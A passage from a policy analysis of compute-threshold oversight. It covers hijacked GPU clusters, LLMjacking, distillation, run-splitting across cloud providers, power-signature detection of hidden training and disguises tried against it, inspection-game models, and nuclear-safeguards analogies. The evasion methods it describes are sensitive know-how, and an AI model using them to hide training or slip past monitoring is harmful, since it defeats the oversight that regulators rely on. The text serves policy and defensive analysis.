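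Counts of servers can mislead in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that researchers at Lumen, a network company, had tracked since April 2026. The campaign infected slightly more servers than the 3,250 chips in the calculation, but its main targets included LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to models elsewhere and needs no AI chip of its own. Jacobs's *Man arrested in $4.5 million cryptojacking attack on international hosting company* reports that an earlier thief broke into over 5,000 customer accounts at a hosting company. The losses came to about $900 per account.

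### Why large training runs suit stolen machines poorly

The intruders in these cases chose work that earns money continuously. Each hijacked machine mines cryptocurrency independently, so when its owner takes it back, the thief loses only that machine's future income. A training run, by contrast, needs thousands of chips working together for months and produces little of value until it is well advanced.

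The cost alone would be hard to overlook. At market rents, 3,250 H100s cost about $214,000 a day, so the largest bill Mandiant saw would cover less than five days of the run. Splitting the work among many victims makes each bill smaller but increases the number of owners who might notice.

Owners do not always notice, however. The ShadowRay intruders kept some machines for at least seven months, and outside researchers found them. One possible reason is that a company with its own hardware or a fixed contract pays the same whatever its machines are doing. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says this is an especially good time for hackers to go unnoticed because companies are only starting to learn how much AI they will use, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong,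 2026) adds that research institutions already use so much computing power that they may overlook some extra load.

These points apply better to a few dozen chips than to thousands. Oligo noted in 2024 that most of the chip types it found on hijacked machines were out of stock, and two years later customers had taken all the on-demand capacity for AI chips. Owners tend to keep scarce hardware busy, so a thief who takes a large share will slow down the owner's work. Companies that earn money directly from each machine have even more reason to watch. The Block's *Luxor hit by AI-enabled attack that redirected client hashrate, says vulnerability patched* (2026) covers an attack on a bitcoin-mining firm whose engineers fixed the fault within two hours and began restoring the machines. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, but the case suggests how fast an attentive owner can react.

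Losing machines without warning does more damage to training than to mining. When one group of chips disappears from a conventional training run, the rest must stop and restart from a saved copy. Suppose an intruder held 65 to 110 clusters, and each owner had a 10 percent chance per month of recovering theirs. The run would lose a cluster every three to five days. Meta's Llama 3.1 run also had frequent failures, but Meta had technicians on site, whereas an intruder cannot send anyone to replace a broken chip.

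Other thieves can also interrupt a hijacker's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw several criminal groups fighting over the same Ray clusters and shutting down each other's programs, along with the owners' legitimate work. A miner can recover by starting again, but an interrupted training run loses any progress since its last saved copy. Shutting down the owner's work also gives the owner a reason to investigate.

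The trade in stolen access seems to be moving even further from what training would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining because it is so lucrative. LLMjacking can run up enormous charges within hours, much faster than mining. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled the keys.

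All of this evidence comes from discovered thefts. A careful group could be training a model on stolen machines today without anyone knowing. The training run would have to be small, though, because a run on thousands of chips would cause the largest bills and the heaviest load, and would last longer than most intruders keep their access.

### Lost machines and smaller tasks

Distributed training weakens part of this argument, because some of its methods let a run continue when a site drops out. An intruder using those methods who lost a cluster would lose only some progress.

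The intruder would still have to replace machines as their owners recovered them. If recovery took ten days on average, a 90-day run would need nine successive sets of victims, or roughly 600 to 1,000 clusters of the size that Lumelsky and Elbaz found. If access lasted seven months, as it did on some machines in the first campaign, one set would be enough. Better training methods therefore help an intruder much more when owners are slow to notice.

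A thief can also choose a smaller task. The table compares training runs of different sizes with the large cluster from the second campaign, assumed to be 30 to 50 H100-equivalents, and with the highest daily bills Mandiant reported, assumed to be $100,000.

| Size of run | Rule that it would cross | H100s for 90 days | Clusters needed | Days at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning | 33 | About 1 | 2 |
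| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty's ban on training | 325 | 7 to 11 | 19 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,250 | 65 to 110 | 190 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 32,500 | 650 to 1,100 | 1,900 |

Theft looks most practical in the top row. Intruders who held one cluster for two or three months could fine-tune an existing model beyond the draft treaty's limit, and those in both ShadowRay campaigns had that long. A ban on training at 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to break this way, but a skilled group might manage it. Using stolen computing power to evade the two laws now in force seems to require both too many victims and too much time.

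Attackers can do some useful work by running finished models, to which compute thresholds don't apply. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects an espionage group linked to China of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside hijacked cloud systems. This would let the group escape a different kind of oversight, the monitoring by AI companies of how customers use their models. The group's earlier intrusions at research institutions sometimes went unnoticed for more than a year, but those intruders were collecting data, which adds much less load than running a large model.

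Distillation also reduces the need for compute. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, which can give the weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities. Techzine reports that campaigns to extract abilities from Google's models this way sometimes exceed 100 million prompts. Stolen accounts suit distillation because the questions can be spread across many accounts, and losing one doesn't ruin the effort. The thief still needs chips to train the weaker model, but perhaps few enough to stay under a threshold.

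### Where theft falls on the restated scale

Measured by compute, the documented thefts belong at E2, which covers runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. The large Ray cluster could have supplied at most about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, and the largest cloud bill would have paid for 5 × 10²³. The compute Oligo estimated for the first campaign would reach E4, but only if one group could combine hundreds of separate clusters into a single run.

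The cyber scales sort these intruders sensibly by skill. The first ShadowRay group may have started before the weakness became public, which would put it at the Defense Science Board's Tier III. The second group used a weakness that had been public for almost two years, which is Tier II work, although its operation was large and persistent. A state espionage group that stays inside research networks for a year belongs higher than either. Getting in often takes less skill than these ranks suggest. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that compromised identities, such as stolen logins, underpinned 83 percent of compromises.

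Skill matters more when the intruder wants to hold many machines for a long time. Controlling 3,250 H100s for 90 days without any owner noticing would probably take an operation at RAND's OC4 level or above, though no public case has tested this. AI tools may lower that requirement as they improve at hacking. An organisation with an OC5 budget could rent about 50 times the compute that a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs, so it would have little need to steal computing time, except perhaps to avoid leaving a record of purchases.

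Theft would most help the hypothetical group of ten intruders with $1 million, who could rent 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If they also stole computing time worth as much as in Mandiant's worst case, and could use it for training, their total would double to about 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary between E2 and E3. The property company with $100 million and no hackers could rent 50 times that total.

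## Where the cyber analogy holds and where it fails

The cyber scales gave sensible ranks to intruders who hijack other people's machines. But they rated a smuggling ring with 7,032 chips on order as amateurs, and they have no level for a government that hides a project within its own borders. The table compares these three cases with the theft of model weights, the crime RAND's levels describe.

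| | Weight theft | Smuggled chips | Secret state project | Hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and money | Usually rise together | Money without hacking skill | Both, but hacking skill hardly matters | Skill can replace money |
| Reuse | One tool serves many operations | Each chip does one job at a time | Each chip does one job at a time | Tools are reusable, machines are not |
| Effect of size | A bigger team can be quieter | More chips leave more records | Large trace, partly shielded by the state | More owners who might notice |
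| Exposure | Hours to copy, often months to prepare | Months of shipments, then as long as the chips run | Over a decade, by the Plan A estimate | Hours to months |
| Who searches | The company, on its own systems | Export officers and customs | Foreign inspectors, with the host's consent | The owner, on its own machines |
| Law | A crime in most countries | Depends on export rules | Lawful at home, if the government says so | A crime in most countries |
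| Drift | AI makes thieves more skilled | Fewer chips needed each year | Leaked methods stretch the hidden chips | Both |

### Skill, money and reusable tools

Both cyber scales combine skill and resources into a single ranking. That works for weight theft because skill can replace spending. A thief who copies GPT-4's weights never has to buy the compute used to train it, which RAND estimates at thousands of chip-years. Someone who wants to train a model can't replace the compute with skill. The Gatekeeper defendants had money and trade contacts, and the chips they ordered would have been enough to cross the European threshold.

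Skill at disguising a workload also matters less than it might seem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers two evaders: a customer who rents chips and passes off training as other work, and a chip owner who hides training from an outside regulator. The owner is harder to monitor in theory, but both face the same physical limit. Running a model takes a forward pass, which produces its output, and training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, and these use energy whatever software the evader writes.

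A single ladder is partly defensible because money can buy skill, as when a rich company hires intruders within months. Very large hidden runs would also need rare engineers, because nobody has publicly trained a model near the European threshold across scattered sites. Skill and money go together at the extremes, where a hobbyist has little of either and a great power has plenty of both. A single ranking is least reliable in the middle, where the prosecuted smugglers are.

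The second difference is that a hacking tool can be reused across many operations, as RAND's discussion of budgets implies, while each hour of a chip's time can be used only once. An owner of 3,250 H100s can complete one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but needs either 180 days or twice as many chips to complete two. This helps a regulator, because anyone who knows how many chips a project has can calculate the most it could train in a given time. No similar calculation exists for a stock of software flaws.

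Another difference is that a hacking tool loses much of its value as soon as it is discovered, which is why strong hackers hold back their best techniques. When one shipment of smuggled chips is seized, the rest still work, so a smuggler gains nothing by leaving chips idle.

Although chips behave unlike a hacking tool, some parts of an evasion effort can be reused. A front company or a shipping route can serve many purchases, and anyone can copy a finished model without limit. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer who trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below. One forbidden training run could then produce many products that each look compliant.

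### Visibility and time

Extra resources often make cyber attackers harder to detect, because a large team can build custom tools and test them against the victim's defences. Someone evading compute oversight would spend extra resources mostly on hardware, which draws power. Until recently, it was unclear how well an inspector could recognise training from power use. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured the rate of false alarms.

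Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power data to estimate how reliably a power meter can reveal AI training. In a conventional training run, all the chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method follows that rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators claimed to be serving finished models but made no other effort to hide the training. This was close to the best result any test could achieve.

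Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm, and only one worked. Its strongest form hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that held at larger scales, which nobody has shown, a $19 million run would cost between $37 million and $70 million.

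These results come from simulation and apply to a building that already has a meter. The method can find undeclared training in a known cluster but cannot find an unknown cluster. Even with the low false-alarm rate, if that rate applied to each site every day, inspectors monitoring 1,000 sites would have about one false alarm to investigate daily. A government can also refuse to let anyone install the meter, and in that case its power does help it avoid detection, as greater capability helps a strong cyber intruder.

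A rich evader without a government's protection might choose many small sites over one large one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a secret network for frontier-scale training would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who would have to keep quiet. Ansari takes doubts about oversight more seriously, suggesting that large runs could become less physically visible within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. The policy scholar Mueller considers it unrealistic to control what he regards as ordinary distributed computing.

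Exposure over time also favours the regulator. An intruder may spend months preparing to steal two terabytes of weights, but copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes only about four and a half hours. A 10²⁵ FLOP run on 3,250 H100s is exposed for 90 days. If the daily 87 percent detection rate were independent from one day to the next, only about one disguised run in 450 would go undetected for three days. The real figure would probably be higher, since a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

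Inspectors lose this advantage when the run ends, because the evader can copy the model and move it elsewhere. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only then has information but no warning. Some violations are also very short. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to the work Ansari cites. The same 3,250 H100s could complete 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for fine-tuning, in about 22 hours. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching someone who trains a large model from scratch, because the run is long, but a poor chance of catching someone who modifies an existing model.

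### Who searches and who hides

RAND's levels rate an intruder against a defended target. In compute oversight, the regulator seeks information and the evader guards it. Network defenders have long complained that they must close every gap while an intruder needs only one. Here the evader has that problem. It must hide purchases, deliveries, electricity use and staff, while an investigator may need only one good lead, such as the tip that exposed the Gatekeeper warehouse.

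A company can search its own network whenever it likes, but a regulator's inspectors need a legal right of entry or the consent of the suspect's government. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, explains that honest governments may refuse because records that prove compliance can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites support military work. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

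RAND has also modelled compute oversight as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Ansari reports RAND's finding that the developer of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, could in theory have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. At October 2026 rents, each job would cost about $19,000, an unremarkable order for a cloud provider. If the jobs were spread across several providers that did not share records, those providers could not add them together.

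The model's remedy combines compute counts with checks that do not depend on a threshold. The main one is a know-your-customer rule, which requires providers to verify who is renting and why. Banks work under similar rules because some customers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The RAND analysis also suggests checking what kind of arithmetic a chip performs, since an unusually high proportion of AI work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total.

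Such checks are harder to use than they sound. Seferis and Fist argue that regulators can detect split runs, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that this requires each provider to recognise training on its own machines. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have reached 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training, and a classifier mislabels 5 percent of those jobs and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 of the undeclared training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

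A simple inspection game, separate from RAND's model, extends the deterrence condition p × C > G and shows which property of an evader matters most. Here p is the chance that the regulator inspects and d the chance that an inspection finds a real violation, while G is still the evader's gain and C its loss if caught. Violations stop paying when

p × d × C > G

Inspections cost the regulator K each, and an undetected violation does harm H. If violations are very rare, inspecting is a waste of money. An inspection pays for itself only if the chance q that the evader is cheating is at least

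q = K / (d × H)

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because constant inspection would stop the cheating and make inspections pointless, but ending inspections would invite cheating again. The game is in equilibrium when the regulator inspects just often enough to remove the expected profit from cheating and the evader cheats with probability q. The next table assumes that an evader who is caught loses ten times what it would gain by cheating, and that the harm from cheating is 100 times the cost of an inspection.

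| Chance that an inspection finds a violation (d) | Inspection rate needed (p) | Cheating rate in balance (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 5% | Impossible | Cheating always pays |

An evader's skill, money and head count matter here only so far as they change d, G or C. Control of territory can lower d directly, so a state can be the hardest case even without hackers. A heavier penalty reduces the number of inspections needed but doesn't change the equilibrium cheating rate, which falls when inspections become cheaper or more accurate. The game assumes that both sides know each other's costs and act rationally. Real regulators can do better by publicly committing to a slightly higher inspection rate than the equilibrium requires.

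Reversing the analogy, so that the evader is the defender, partly repairs it. RAND's five security levels would then describe how well a project guards its secret, and RAND's operational capacity levels would describe the intelligence service trying to learn it. Vetted staff, compartmentalized information and isolated networks would all help a covert project. The fit is still imperfect because RAND's measures protect weights inside a building whose existence is public, while an evader may also have to hide the building.

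### The same purchase under different laws

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, though governments authorise their own spies to do it. A scale of cyber attackers can therefore leave out legality. But a compute contract that is lawful in one country may be evasion in another, or in the same country a year later.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, which American law permits. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of this access, but the second Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised version. Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose the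 bill. CNAS (2026) argues that the United States lacks appropriate oversight of cloud operations that affect national security.

If the bill became law and covered those contracts, customers who kept renting would become evaders, though their capabilities would be unchanged. An analyst therefore has to work out which rule applies before ranking anyone, a step that a company defending its own network can usually skip.

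Common rules would narrow the problem. Ansari suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Cloud providers could apply shared rules as banks do, for example by warning a customer whose accumulated chip-hours reach a set fraction of a threshold. This approach would miss anyone who trains on their own hardware, since they deal with no provider. Governments could also stay outside the group.

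### Cheaper training and more skilled attackers

Like any fixed scale, a scale of evaders goes out of date, in this case because training becomes cheaper and AI gives unskilled people new abilities.

Sytsma's RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models the first change. Each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate.

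The hypothetical hacking group's $1 million rents 5 × 10²³ FLOP today. If the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year, the group's effective compute grows about fourfold a year. In a little over two years, it could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. That would use only about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

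Legislators can change a threshold, but they are likely to do so late. The EU AI Act allows updates but gives no formula for them. Ansari also lists ways to improve a model that a count of its training compute misses, such as letting the finished model use more computation on each answer. Cyber defenders have a related problem when new tools spread, but their estimates of an attacker's budget aren't usually fixed in law.

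The evidence on attackers' skills comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It measures the length of the cyber tasks an AI system can complete on its own, defined as the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At the revised rate, the length grows nearly sixfold per year, instead of a little under threefold.

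In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also solved AISI's other simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. AISI cautions that the simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them does not mean success against a well-guarded company.

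People who use AI as an assistant have gained less in controlled tests. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. AI generally produced no statistically significant improvement in completing whole attacks. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it may understate what novices could do with newer ones.

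These findings could make the lower cyber levels less accurate, because an AI system that did the work of several specialists would let a lone OC2 attacker mount a stronger operation for the same money. The effect is smaller in compute oversight, because a more capable AI system does not give the attacker more chips. If AI raised a ten-person group from OC3 to OC4, the group's $1 million would still rent 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

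Better hacking can still help evaders get around a shortage of chips. They could steal computing time, a training method or the weights of a finished model. The hijacking cases suggest that stolen computing time is hard to sustain for a large run, but stolen methods reduce the compute needed and stolen weights remove the need for a run. A regulator who counts only chips would miss both, so weight security and compute oversight have to work together against a skilled group. Better AI analysis may also help inspectors, but Daley warns that it would extract more unrelated secrets from the same records, which could make governments share less.

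### What carries over

Graded protection still applies despite all seven differences. The Defense Science Board's study compares cyber defence with the campaign against German submarines and with nuclear deterrence, where a combination of measures contained risks that nobody could eliminate. A regulator can also combine measures. Company reports and provider checks suit firms with a reputation to lose, registries and paid informants suit smugglers, and intelligence work is needed for states. The regulator has to decide how much effort to devote to each group.

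Compute oversight can also raise an opponent's cost, as cyber defense does, and the increase is easier to measure. Rahman's memory limit on unregistered clusters would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, and MIRI estimates that it would nearly double the cost at frontier scale. Either increase could stop a company weighing evasion against the cost of compliance, but probably not a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

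Insiders remain important, but their role is partly reversed. A disloyal employee is a danger to a company guarding model weights, whereas an evader has to worry that any technician or bookkeeper could inform on it. Regulators also face insider threats, since a clerk who can edit a chip registry is more useful to a smuggler than a team of hackers. RAND's measures against insiders, such as background checks and shared control over sensitive actions, would suit the registry well.

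Deterrence is still the main answer to the most capable attackers, and it is easier to apply to compute because a cyber attack can be hard to trace, while a hidden data centre has a fixed location. The government that controls the land will struggle to deny all knowledge of a large one. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand which breaches are serious and what the consequences will be, such as closer inspection or the loss of mutual market access. These threats work only if cheating is discovered early and the gain from it is limited. Daley notes that a state which expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

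### Nuclear safeguards: quantity and time

Nuclear inspectors have long faced states that might cheat, but their basic method does not rank those states. The IAEA developed its Safeguards Criteria, a set of checks for each type of facility, between 1988 and 1995. The amount and type of nuclear material determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors check. The criteria assume that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever its circumstances.

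The system's targets depend on two numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Detection time is the longest period that should pass between a diversion and its discovery.

The IAEA sets detection time to match conversion time, the time needed to turn diverted nuclear material into weapon parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this rule cautiously assumes the state has already built every secret facility it needs, tested its processes on substitute materials, and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, so it lacks only the nuclear material. Inspectors must then notice the loss before the state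 can use the material.

### A significant quantity of compute

An equivalent for compute has to count chips and time together. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a weapon however long a state keeps it, but a chip contributes a little more every day. At 40 percent of its top speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The number of hidden chips that matters is therefore

chips = threshold in FLOP / (3.4 × 10¹⁹ × detection time in days)

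The table gives the number of H100s that would complete a run just as the inspectors discovered them. The figures are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

| Threshold | Found in 30 days | Found in 90 days | Found in one year | Found in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 970 | 325 | 80 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,700 | 3,250 | 800 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 97,000 | 32,500 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

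The faster inspectors discover missing chips, the more chips can go missing without threatening the treaty's training ban. With a registry updated every 90 days, as in the draft treaty, inspectors would have to notice 325 missing H100s to protect the ban. If discovery took two years, 40 would be enough to break it.

A planner who followed the nuclear example would be more cautious and assume that the evader already had its data, staff and tested software, and that its chips ran at the higher speed Scher and colleagues use. That divides every entry by 2.5, leaving 130 H100s for the treaty ban and 1,300 for the European threshold if detection takes 90 days.

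The goal also needs a detection probability. Daley asks how large a run the regime must detect, with what probability and how quickly. One answer might be a 90 percent chance of finding 1,300 undeclared H100s within 90 days. Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that such a goal is realistic for metered buildings, where they could give a detection rate, detection time and false-alarm rate together. No comparable figures exist for finding chips in unknown locations.

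Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because a registry can count them one by one. A plant that processes nuclear material in bulk cannot measure it perfectly, so its books and measurements always differ slightly. But the target for chips is very demanding, since some 1,300 chips are about one in 15,500 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Even if governments traced 98.5 percent of chips, as the Plan A modellers expect, the number left untraced would be more than 200 times as large.

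### Where the nuclear version falls short

Unlike the significant quantity of plutonium, a significant quantity of chips would shrink as research advances. If training methods improve threefold annually, a model that takes 1,300 H100s to train today would take about 430 next year and fewer than 50 in three years. Inspectors would need to lower the target constantly, and after a few revisions it would be about the number of chips a university department has.

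The nuclear system also accounts for the starting material, because low-enriched uranium takes longer to convert than plutonium metal. Compute oversight would need similar categories, since a developer who starts with a downloadable model may need less than 1 percent of the compute required to train one from scratch. The significant quantity of compute for fine-tuning would be very small, and anyone could already download the model, which is the equivalent of the nuclear material.

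A finished model is also harder for inspectors to contain than a bomb. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can still account for it and demand its return, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, so they have to discover the training run before it ends. This requirement is stricter than matching detection time to conversion time, because inspectors would also need time to confirm the violation and persuade governments to act.

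Accounting for declared material is not enough in the nuclear case either. In the early 1990s the IAEA found undeclared material and activities in some states whose declared facilities were already under its safeguards. It began strengthening the system in 1993 and adopted a model agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors more information and access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could still conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards that year. For 61 others it could vouch only for declared material.

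The IAEA has also partly returned to judging individual states. Since 2014 it has tailored every new inspection plan to six factors, which include a state's technical capabilities, how well it cooperates and how easily inspectors can work there. Suspicion about the government's intentions is not one of them. Compute inspectors would face the same pressure to adapt, because looking equally hard for 130 hidden H100s in every country would waste effort on places with few chips and no one able to use them.

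Governments would still have to negotiate the targets. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. No calculation could settle how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the two countries signed only the partial ban. Negotiators choosing between 130 chips and 3,250, or between 30 days and 90, would face the same kind of decision, but about a quantity that changed during the talks.
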